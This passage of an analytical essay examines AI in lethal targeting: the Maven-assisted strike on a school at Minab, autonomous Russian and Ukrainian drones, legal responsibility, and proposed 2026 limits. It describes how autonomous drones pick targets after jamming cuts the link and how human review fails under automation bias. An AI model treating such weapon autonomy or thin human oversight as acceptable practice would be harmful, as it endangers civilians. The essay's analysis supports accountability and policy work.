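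The investigation's findings could show what that person knew, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. KEYT reported that an independent team had sent its findings to Central Command in April. An official said the delay was due to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon had also put off a separate review of the intelligence. Members of Congress asked for the investigation's findings in July and again in October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) then reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the 3 November elections.

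An American official told the Associated Press, in an article published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit a school. Explaining a complicated failure can take months.

### How long could a reviewer spend on each target?

A single commander approving 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Central Command presumably divided the work, but its number of reviewers is not public. The table shows the average time available per target if each reviewer spent a 12-hour day only on reviews. The figures of 20 and 2,000 people come from the comparison between the Army exercises and the 2003 targeting cell.

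| Reviewers | People who check each target | Time for each check |
|---|---|---|
| 5, on the day | 1 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20, on the day | 1 | 14.4 minutes |
| 20, on the day | 2 | 7.2 minutes |
| 20, over the two days before | 1 | 28.8 minutes |
| 2,000, on the day | 1 | 24 hours |

These averages overstate the time a small cell has to review each target, because its members also have to choose weapons, follow earlier strikes and talk to the units involved. Fourteen minutes may be enough to review an isolated missile launcher in the desert, but not a building in a town.

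Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 can mislead, though, because most of the work on a fixed target may take place long before a war. If Albergotti's sources are right about the Minab compound, analysts and lawyers had worked on it for years, and the final review was one of several. Many other bases and headquarters on the first day's list would also have had this earlier work, though perhaps not all the targets did. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials added hundreds of new locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

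Preparing targets early gives analysts more time, but the facts can change before a strike. Whether a building is a lawful target in 2026 cannot be determined from work done in 2015, so someone has to update that work. This need not take long. If an analyst spent ten minutes per target comparing a current image with an old one and searching for the site online, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 people.

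Ten minutes is an assumption, and some sites would need much longer. But the evidence here was easy to find. Albergotti writes that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Lack of time is therefore a weak excuse for missing it. The United States had chosen when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day, so its commanders could have allowed time for a last check or postponed strikes on any unchecked sites.

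They could also have slowed down afterwards. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 13,000 targets had been struck after one month, an average of more than 400 a day. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the American total at 13,500 strikes, almost all supported by Maven, and criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a pause might have been useful in March, because once officers knew that an old entry had led them to a school, they had reason to suspect other old entries in the same database.

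### Bad data or bad AI?

Those who blame the data have a strong case. The building had a military past, the official database still recorded it as military, and a person's correction was stuck in another system. Planners with paper maps could have made the same mistake. The Yeshiva World notes that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so it would have started from the same wrong entry as human planners.

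But the wrong data only explain why the site looked like a target, not why nobody found the error before the missiles were launched. Bloomberg's sources attribute that partly to overreliance on Maven. The database entry that listed the building as a naval facility was some years old. When software puts that building on a list of recommended targets for the next day, the recommendation looks like a current assessment, although it may rest on no new evidence. The operators in the second Patriot shootdown may have made a similar mistake when they took reports from two batteries as independent confirmation of a missile.

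Maven can also increase the number of mistaken strikes without adding any errors of its own. Suppose one in every 500 entries on a target list is a civilian building, and reviewers catch none of them. An army that strikes 100 targets a day will hit such a building about once every five days. If it strikes 1,000 a day, it will hit two a day. A faster campaign will also reach less important sites that a slower one might never have attacked. A disused corner of a provincial naval compound could easily be one of them, though nobody has published where Minab ranked.

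The mistake at Minab was about who used a building that everyone could see, and it came from a record that people had made. Maven's accuracy in identifying objects, which critics often cite as a weakness, therefore has little bearing on the strike. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures matter for finding lorries or launchers in images, but they may no longer describe Maven well, as CSIS reports that it has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

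Albergotti claims that AI would probably have avoided the error. That is plausible for a system set up to compare new images with old ones and search public listings. It is less persuasive as a defence of the system Central Command used, which by Bloomberg's account had access to a great deal of data and still recommended the school.

There is also little evidence on whether Maven reduces civilian deaths in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. But that was a different war, the technology was at an early stage, and an increase in deaths after the military introduced Maven would not prove that Maven caused it. Better evidence would require records of which strikes used AI and their outcomes. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about an American strike in February 2024, a military spokesperson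 said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without such records, the Pentagon cannot determine how often its reviewers correct the software, or whether they are getting better or worse at it.

The division of work also makes responsibility hard to assign. Palantir builds the platform, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database, and Central Command approves the strikes. A software company can reasonably argue that it isn't responsible for the data its customers enter, but that argument is weaker when the software recommends attacks as well as displaying data, because its designers then choose how prominently to show the age of the evidence. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, however, users did receive warnings, and the greater fault lies with the people who ignored them and the commanders who allowed it. When Bloomberg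 asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the flaws in its database, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed instead to the thoroughness of its analysts' work.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. By his account, the military came to depend on fast software after losing many of the people best able to question the results.

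### What was the approval worth?

Officials say that people approved the Minab strike, and no published account contradicts them, so by the usual definition there was a human in the loop. People had also made most of the other targeting decisions. Leaders chose to attack the Revolutionary Guard, planners set the day, and analysts had identified the building years earlier. Maven reportedly recommended this particular site. The biggest gap is in judging the expected harm to others. If the staff assumed that the building was part of a naval base, any estimate they made would have left out the children inside.

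The reviewers lacked the most important fact, that the target was a school. Even with training, legal advice and a detailed file, they could have approved it because the file listed it as a naval facility. Another hour with the same file might not have helped, but the 2019 note probably would have, even if they had only a minute to read it. If the alerts worked as CNN's sources describe, though, the reviewers knew that their information was old. That gave them a reason to doubt the target, even if they couldn't tell what was wrong.

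How long staff had to review each target is unknown. The best published evidence is Bloomberg's report that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, but that doesn't show how long staff spent on each site. O'Connor writes that, according to former officials, the software largely performed as programmed, while the people behind it may not have been able to keep up. If so, commanders were approving targets faster than their staff could check them, and could have corrected this by approving fewer.

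The reviewers' power to refuse a target probably depended on their reason for objecting. Albergotti's experts say that a site identified as a school would have come off the list, so an officer who knew about the school could almost certainly have stopped the strike. An officer who knew only that the pictures were old would have had to hold up a target on the opening day of a war over a possible error, and the same objection could have applied to hundreds of other targets. The word "expediency" in CNN's report suggests that people felt pressure not to hold up targets.

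The directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover the strike, since a Tomahawk sent to a fixed location does not select its own target and Maven only proposed one. The Pentagon's AI principles apply to Maven, but they do not require anyone to look at a recent image before approving a target, or specify what should happen when the software warns that a file is out of date.

### More checking, much of it by AI

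Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information on civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

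These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. In the procedure Albergotti describes, software compared the images only after a person noticed something odd. Software that compares images for every target could find a new wall or play area that a tired analyst would miss. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also favour automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies.

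However, the old platform reportedly had warnings too. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings, and a new check flags four of them, along with one in ten of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 104 flags, 100 of them false alarms. At half an hour each, five people could examine them all in a 12-hour shift. But if commanders let staff dismiss flags to keep to a schedule, reviewers may soon learn that nearly all of them are false and stop examining them properly. The check would also miss the fifth civilian building, and the lack of a flag might make people more confident about bombing it.

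A warning gives better protection if it blocks the strike until a named person has examined new evidence and recorded a reason for continuing. It is unclear from the published descriptions of the changes whether Maven now works this way. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a false entry may remain there even after an analyst spots the problem and removes the target from one day's list. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

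## Drones in Ukraine: a person picks the place, the machine picks the object

At Minab, people had chosen the missiles' destination before launch. Some drones in Ukraine partly determine theirs in flight, mainly because both armies fill the front with radio noise that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that doesn't need the link can keep going when jamming cuts it.

Pilots and commanders give up different amounts of the decision. In the most common arrangement, a pilot marks an object and software finishes the dive. A Russian drone sent to a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly had to choose what to hit once it got there. In a Ukrainian test in 2024, ten drones reportedly searched a stretch of the front and attacked whatever they found.

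### Finishing the dive without a pilot

The pilot flies by video, finds a target such as an army lorry, and marks it on the screen. The software then follows that patch of the image and keeps steering the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, describes drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack by themselves.

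Here a person still makes nearly all the decisions. The pilot has looked at the lorry and its surroundings and chosen to attack it. He loses only the chance to call off the attack in its final seconds. For example, a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers the last 600 metres in 20 seconds (the speed and distance are invented). An artillery crew cannot call off a shot after firing either, and usually has a poorer view of the target.

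The software may protect bystanders. Without it, a drone that loses its link near a village could come down on anything. But it also allows attacks where jamming would have prevented them, so it could reduce the harm from each attack and still increase total harm.

The arrangement depends on the software tracking the object the pilot marked. If the lorry drives behind some trees and a tractor comes out the other side, the software may follow the tractor. A developer has to decide what the drone should do when it loses its target. It could crash in an empty field, fly on to the last known position, or look for something similar. If it looks for something similar, the pilot has given it a type of target and a place to search, perhaps without realising it. A newsletter article, craigssmith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, argues that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous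 weapons is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit. It can be narrow in this case because a software update could change what the drone does after losing the lorry without changing anything the pilot sees.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia in waves on Monday 6 July 2026. According to the Ukrainian officials and specialists cited by The Insider, operators had directed one drone to a particular petrol station, and its software was trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded before reaching the tanks. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel over the area. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

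The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian model that looks like a small aeroplane. Meduza reports that it was flying in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones over the city since May. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared in August, so there is no Russian account of what the drone was for or why anyone chose a petrol station.

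The hour of the strike matters for judging how many bystanders to expect, but it is unclear from local reports. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported at 9.57 that morning that a drone had hit a petrol station and wounded three people. At 17.23 KP.UA reported that Russia had attacked a station "again", killing a woman and injuring at least ten people. By evening, the emergency service counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and Holovne v Ukraini quoted it as calling this a morning attack. The last two counts both total 11 people, so they probably describe the same strike. The three people reported wounded before ten o'clock may have been the first victims found from that strike, or the victims of an earlier drone.

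There was more than one such attack. The news agency UNN wrote that petrol stations had been under attack since the morning. Three days later, a strike on a station in the city started a fire, killed one person and injured three, according to DSnews. DSnews did not say how the drone found its target. But the repeated strikes suggest that people had decided to attack petrol stations, whatever part the software played in any one strike.

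### What the wreckage can prove

Ukrainian investigators found the evidence for autonomy in the wreckage of this drone and similar ones. Each finding supports a different part of the claim.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering by radio | A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either |
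| A camera and an Nvidia computer | The drone could process images on board | It may have used them only to navigate |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | It could keep to its planned course by sight | Whether it could choose a target |
| Code listing kinds of object to attack | The software could choose a target | Whether it had chosen one before the crash |

The code is the most important evidence, because the other three findings would also fit a drone that navigates by camera and dives at a point on the map. Investigators could read the code because the computer was unencrypted, and they say it showed which categories of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Outsiders have not published the code or a full list of the categories. dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* describes propane tanks only as the "likely"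 target.

Reporters from The New York Times saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that both were its Jetson Orin modules. This is good independent evidence of the hardware, but not of how the software behaved. The module costs a few hundred dollars and can be used in all kinds of robots. According to The Insider, Ukrainian military intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia told Gizmodo that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

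Ukrainian officials have an interest in the story because it presents Russia as reckless and puts pressure on Western governments to stop the trade in such chips. That is no reason to dismiss their findings, which fit earlier evidence. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" already used a fully autonomous drone in combat, a different model called the V2U. The V2U also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it, and it reportedly chose targets and flew in coordinated groups, using visual markings. However, CSIS also relies on Ukrainian technical analysis for this, so the two cases are not fully independent.

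The V2U's record also casts some doubt on whether Zaporizhzhia was the first case of its kind. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called it the first documented instance of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. But according to the CSIS paper, Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both can be true if those casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough. Earlier casualties would matter here mainly because they would have warned whoever sent the drones to Zaporizhzhia.

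The drone was probably built to pick its own target and probably flew without a pilot, but it is much less certain that it picked a target on this flight. The Insider's sources say that it selected one in the final stretch, but the drone hit a building first, and the reports do not mention any record of the camera's view. Investigators may have inferred the selection from the code.

The software was reportedly looking for tanks, and these three people died because the drone failed to avoid a building, not because the software selected them as targets. Drones that have a pilot or follow coordinates can also hit buildings. But the lack of a pilot probably still mattered, since someone watching the video might have steered around the building or seen people and turned away. The strike is therefore weak evidence about how well machines recognise targets, but better evidence about what happens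 when nobody can intervene.

### Ten drones and an area

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described the 2024 test to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, and the magazine published the story on 10 June 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area".

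The ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, according to dev.ua, and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). He said the drones had no connection to their operators and sent back no video. Drones with human pilots later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

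That is weak evidence for the first deliberate killings of soldiers by autonomous drones. AI Directory notes that no recording showed what the drones attacked, and that Kokhanovskyy's team concluded afterwards that the drones had killed the soldiers. On an active front, artillery or another drone could have killed them. If each of the ten drones had struck a different target, the two dead soldiers and the truck would account for only three. The others may have crashed, missed, hit the same truck, or struck something the later flights did not find.

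Other details are also vague. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. SOFX says it took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and wants his government to relax its rules on autonomy, so he has reasons to make the test sound impressive. But he was admitting to something his government says it does not do, and if he had invented the test, he might have claimed a bigger result than a couple of soldiers and a truck.

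Someone must have given the software some description of people, vehicles or both, because a drone that attacked literally "everything", as he put it, would attack the first tree it saw. That description is the most important part of the human instruction, and it has not been published. A drone that recognises military lorries poses different risks from one that attacks any warm object the size of a person.

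### How would the American directive classify them?

The American directive does not bind Ukraine or Russia, but its definitions can still be applied to the three kinds of attack. The table uses the six targeting decisions, on the assumption that the reported facts are true.

| Decision | Pilot marks an object | Zaporizhzhia | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Pilot or commander | People, who chose petrol stations and trained the software on tanks | People, but apparently very broadly |
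| Place and time | Pilot | Operators | Operators set the area; the drones set the exact place and moment |
| Particular object | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Identity | Pilot, by video | Software | Software |
| Expected harm to others | Pilot, until the link fails | Operators before launch, if anyone | Operators before launch, if anyone |
| Whether to go ahead or call off | Pilot, until the link fails | Operators, at launch only | Operators, at launch only |

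A drone that completes a dive its pilot began is semi-autonomous, because it is intended to hit only the target an operator selected. If its software follows a tractor by mistake, the drone has malfunctioned but is still semi-autonomous. If its developers designed it to look for another vehicle whenever it lost the first, it is an autonomous weapon.

The drones in the 2024 test are the easiest to classify. They were autonomous weapons, because nobody had selected a particular soldier or truck and "anything in this area" is not a specific target group. The exemption for certain defensive weapons would not have covered them, because they attacked people.

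The Zaporizhzhia case is harder to classify, even though journalists have generally called the drone fully autonomous. Suppose the operators had looked at a satellite picture, counted three propane tanks at the station and sent the drone to hit one of them. Those tanks are arguably as specific a group as a particular flotilla, so the drone would be semi-autonomous even though the software chose among them. If the operators instead knew only that petrol stations often have such tanks, they would have chosen a type of object and a place to look for it, and the drone would be autonomous.

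The reports do not make clear which classification applies. The Insider says that operators directed the drone to a specific station, while dev.ua says that they programmed it to fly to the area of a station. If the software would also have accepted a tank in the yard next door, the second classification is clearly right. That classification seems more likely, because the code reportedly listed categories of objects and nobody has reported that it contained the positions of particular tanks. As with the artillery shell that senses tanks, the classification depends on what the users had selected, not on the hardware.

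Both attacks could have met the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" on Horowitz's reading, which requires an informed human decision before the use of force. The 2024 test could pass if a commander had good reason to think that only enemy soldiers were in the area, and the Zaporizhzhia strike could pass if a commander had considered the station, the tanks and the people nearby. Neither attack would fail just because a machine chose the object. The directive's rules on testing would be a bigger obstacle. An armed force that first tests a weapon in battle has not shown beforehand that it works there, and a drone that cannot get round a building next to its target is not ready for use in a city. A Small Wars Journal article calls on the Pentagon to specify when people can be out of the loop, especially where jamming is heavy.

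The classes are also a poor guide to the danger to civilians. The drones with the vaguest instruction reportedly killed soldiers at the front, while a drone with a narrower one killed three civilians. The most likely explanation is that people chose a battlefield for the first drones and a city petrol station for the other.

### What could a person have judged before launch?

The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone could not judge anything after it left, but beforehand they could have considered whether the station supplied Ukrainian forces or only motorists, how many people would be there at that hour, and what stood between the drone's route and the station's tanks. A station that fuels military vehicles might be a lawful target, but there is no public evidence on whether this one did. The drone carried pictures of the terrain for navigation, so its operators, or whoever prepared its route,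 had images that may well have shown the building it hit.

They also had to consider what would happen if the strike went as planned. A burning propane tank can explode, and the tanks stood at a station where people were filling their cars. The strike damaged cars at the site, according to the regional governor, quoted by RBC-Ukraine. The invented figures below show how the time of day and the drone's reliability could affect the expected number of deaths.

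| What the drone does | Chance | Deaths at 9 a.m. | Deaths at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the tanks | 60% | 8 | 1 |
| Hits the building beside the station | 20% | 3 | 0 |
| Comes down somewhere else | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for each drone launched | | 5.5 | 0.7 |

Choosing the night over the morning would reduce the expected deaths by almost nine-tenths, without any change to the software. If engineers fixed the fault so that the drone always avoided the building, it would reach the tanks 80 per cent of the time, and the average for a morning attack would rise to 6.5 deaths. The attack would become more deadly because the greatest danger came from the decision to blow up propane tanks at a busy petrol station. Critics who treat the collision as the main failure at Zaporizhzhia risk missing this.

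The software may have influenced the choice of hour, though. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures could need daylight, unless it has a thermal camera or some other aid. If so, the technology that let the operators avoid jamming also gave them a reason to fly during the hours when most people are out.

By the three tests, these operators were better placed to exercise judgment than most of the people in the earlier cases. Their target was a fixed place and, as far as anyone knows, posed no immediate threat to them, so they had time. A map and the time of day would have given them the most important information. If the fatal drone flew later in the day, news reports had already shown that people were being hurt at petrol stations. It is unknown whether they could have refused in practice, because little is public about the unit and its orders. If they considered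 the bystanders and launched anyway, they exercised judgment, but badly or criminally. Other attacks in the same city that week involved no reported autonomy. RBC-Ukraine lists a guided-bomb strike on a business that killed one person on 3 July and a drone attack that evening that killed a post office worker.

In the 2024 test, those who launched the drones needed to know who was in the area and who might enter it. In the roughly ten minutes the drones took to arrive, someone walking at five kilometres an hour could cover more than 800 metres, so a person well outside the area at launch could have been inside it when the search began. The commander might have known that no Ukrainian patrol was due and that the residents had left, but he could not have known whether a Russian soldier would be wounded or trying to surrender when the drone found him. The law of war forbids attacking soldiers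 in either condition, and a pilot watching by video could at least have seen raised hands.

More preparation cannot remove this limit, because no one can judge in advance whether a particular soldier will surrender. So a commander cannot make every judgment the law requires before sending a drone to look for people, but might be able to before sending one to an isolated tank.

### Who is responsible when nobody saw the target?

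One view is that nothing has changed, and the operators who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does and for the precautions they should have taken. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) summarises this view before disagreeing with it. Small Wars Journal likewise states that commanders are legally responsible for the actions of the systems they use. The rule is attractive because it stops commanders from blaming the software and gives whoever launches the drone a reason to find out how it behaves.

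Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks this fails in practice. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack. When jamming cuts a drone off, only what people did before launch can count, and at that point they had trained the software to recognise a category but had not seen the target. He asks of the people who died in Zaporizhzhia, "Who intended those deaths?", and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for launching a system that kills in unforeseeable ways while nobody is watching.

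He is right about the difficulty, but Zaporizhzhia is an awkward example. According to the account he relies on, operators sent the drone to destroy tanks at a petrol station. If they knew the station was civilian, they intended to attack a civilian object, and it makes no difference which tank the software would have picked. Artillery crews have long fired at places they couldn't see, and courts do not need proof that a gunner knew the names of the people in the building.

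A prosecutor also does not always have to prove that the attacker wanted particular people to die. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers someone who launches an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. The operators' knowledge of the station and the hour would be central evidence. A prosecutor would still have to identify them, prove what they knew, and get them into court, which is very hard while they are in Russia. Those obstacles would be much the same if a pilot had steered the drone.

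The gap that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes is more serious when operators knowingly take a risk. For example, a commander might send a poorly tested drone to attack military lorries on a road, knowing that it sometimes mistakes buses for lorries. If it hits a bus, he was reckless, but he did not intend that attack or know it would happen. The International Criminal Court's general rule on intent makes recklessness hard to punish. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was more willing to accept recklessness as enough for guilt in cases of attacks on civilians, so the outcome may depend on the court as well as the weapon.

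That commander would also have been reckless if he had seen the road by video an hour earlier. Criminal law requires a high degree of knowledge, but autonomous weapons let people act with only a rough idea of what will happen. That mismatch is therefore a bigger problem than the fact that nobody saw the target. The less a commander learns about his drone's errors, the harder it may be to convict him. A rule that punished commanders for using a weapon without adequate testing would remove the advantage of not knowing, and a court could apply it without deciding what anyone intended to happen to a particular bus.

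Criminal guilt is only one kind of responsibility. A state is answerable under international law for violations by its armed forces, without proof of what an individual operator intended. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Company liability would need careful limits, because the firm that trained a drone to attack propane tanks knew what it was making, whereas Nvidia sold a general-purpose computer that somebody resold.

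All of these approaches need evidence, and autonomous drones may leave little. Small Wars Journal points out that there may be no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that verifying what the drones saw or targeted on jammed missions is impossible. Zaporizhzhia is a partial exception. Investigators could read the list of targets from the computer, but only because its makers had not encrypted it, which they could easily do in future. In the 2024 test, the only evidence was what later flights happened to find on the ground. If one of the ten drones had killed a civilian or a surrendering soldier, the people who launched it might never have known.

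### Makers who keep a person at the last step

Kokhanovskyy called the attack a one-time test. According to another Small Wars Journal article, he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones in which people are needed only at the last step. AI Directory reports that a Ukrainian commander told New Scientist his unit uses only semi-autonomous tools, with a person picking the target and starting the attack.

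Ukraine's rules support the same conclusion, but accounts of them differ. An article in Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Read literally, that would outlaw the widely used software that finishes a pilot's dive. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people. This version is more believable because it fits what Ukrainian units openly do. It might also allow the tests in Crimea that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described, in which AI systems select targets by themselves, provided that they attack only objects. No deaths from those tests have been reported.

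The rules may not last. Officials at the London event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax them, and Kokhanovskyy thinks they should change. One academic who commented on the 2024 test, by contrast, argued that it must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily more effective. That may be so, since ten drones for a couple of soldiers and a truck is not an obvious success. But Ukraine might have stopped for other reasons, such as its own rules, the cost, or the quality of the software two years ago.

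If one operator had to approve each attack and all 64 interceptors found something within the same minute, she would have less than a second for each decision. Approving the whole launch at once would give her more time, but she would be deciding to open fire without choosing any particular target. A single approval might be reasonable for interceptors meant to stop incoming drones over empty country, but it would be much harder to defend for drones released against people on the ground.

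## Attempts to write a stricter rule in 2026

The American directive sets no limit on how much one approval can cover, so it is unclear whether an operator who launches 64 interceptors with a single approval is using "appropriate" judgment. In 2026 a Senate committee, a UN expert group and the AI company Anthropic each proposed firmer limits. Most would not have bound the armies in the earlier cases, but it is still useful to ask which attacks they would have prevented if they had.

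### The directive and its definitions

The 2023 version of the directive was still the department's policy when senators took up the subject in June 2026, and some people still believed that it banned autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper updated in March, points out that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. It is harder to tell whether the deputy secretary has ever waived the senior review, because the department declined in 2023 to discuss individual weapons.

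Some critics would keep the directive and fix its definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons". An update could settle whether "identification" of a target means a decision to attack it, which the 2023 wording left unclear. It would help less in a case like Zaporizhzhia, where the classification depends on what the operators had chosen, which nobody outside their unit knows.

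S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would write the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon into law almost unchanged. The bill would still let software find targets and point them out to the operator, so it would change nothing for an officer who approves a name after listening to a voice for twenty seconds. Its main effect would be to stop the department from changing the definition on its own, as it did in 2023.

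### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only designs that allow people to exercise that judgment. Under the committee's wording, the department would be in breach if a commander launched a well-designed drone without thinking. The committee's rule is stricter, but a breach would be hard to prove while "appropriate" is undefined.

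The draft also requires the design and use of these systems to leave commanders and operators with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This requirement probably adds less, since a commander can be responsible for an attack he never properly considered.

Under the more concrete requirements, operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene in or end what it is doing. The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data, keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and have fail-safes that allow manual control.

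A strict reading of this list would have ruled out the ten Ukrainian drones of 2024 and the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody could supervise either attack after launch. It would also rule out the future missile that Horowitz considers acceptable, which looks for its own target and cannot be called back. But a lawyer could argue that a timer that destroys the weapon after ten minutes is a method of termination, and that watching the launch is supervision of a kind. The Pentagon would have good reason to argue this, because one of the main attractions of autonomous weapons is that they work without a radio link, and the same committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

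The draft might have helped most in the Patriot case. It calls for tests of whether systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and for a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record would have made it harder for the Army to ignore the near misses reported in 1991 and the classification errors that its own tests later revealed. However, the office that would oversee the new testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds that same year.

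The provisions cover military AI as well as weapons, so they would apparently apply to Maven, which the directive does not cover. They would not have stopped the Minab strike. People were supervising Maven and could have intervened, but they did not know that the target was a school. The required records could have shown investigators which data the recommendation was based on, and perhaps whether the file carried a warning.

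The committee wrote a flat ban on the military using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a wider ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

Most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted it into the base draft, which gave it better prospects than the other Democratic bills introduced that summer. But a committee draft has no legal force, and the two houses often drop or rewrite such provisions when they negotiate the final bill.

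*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 raised a more basic objection. They said human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions that AI helps to make. The experiments on automation bias and Minab both support them. The committee's list deals mainly with whether people are able to stop a system, so a reviewer who could stop it but saw no reason to would satisfy nearly all of the list.

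### A limit set by contract

Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven. In February 2026, shortly before the war with Iran, the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's best argument was that a private company should not decide how an elected government fights. But suppliers often refuse to sell a product for a purpose it cannot reliably serve, and a company may know its model's weaknesses better than a general does. Anthropic's limits would not have affected the Minab strike, since Maven only recommended the target and people approved it. A contract also binds only one supplier, so a government that dislikes the terms can buy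 a model from another.

### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its expert group adopted a report with "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement. The group did not decide whether that agreement would be binding.

Legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

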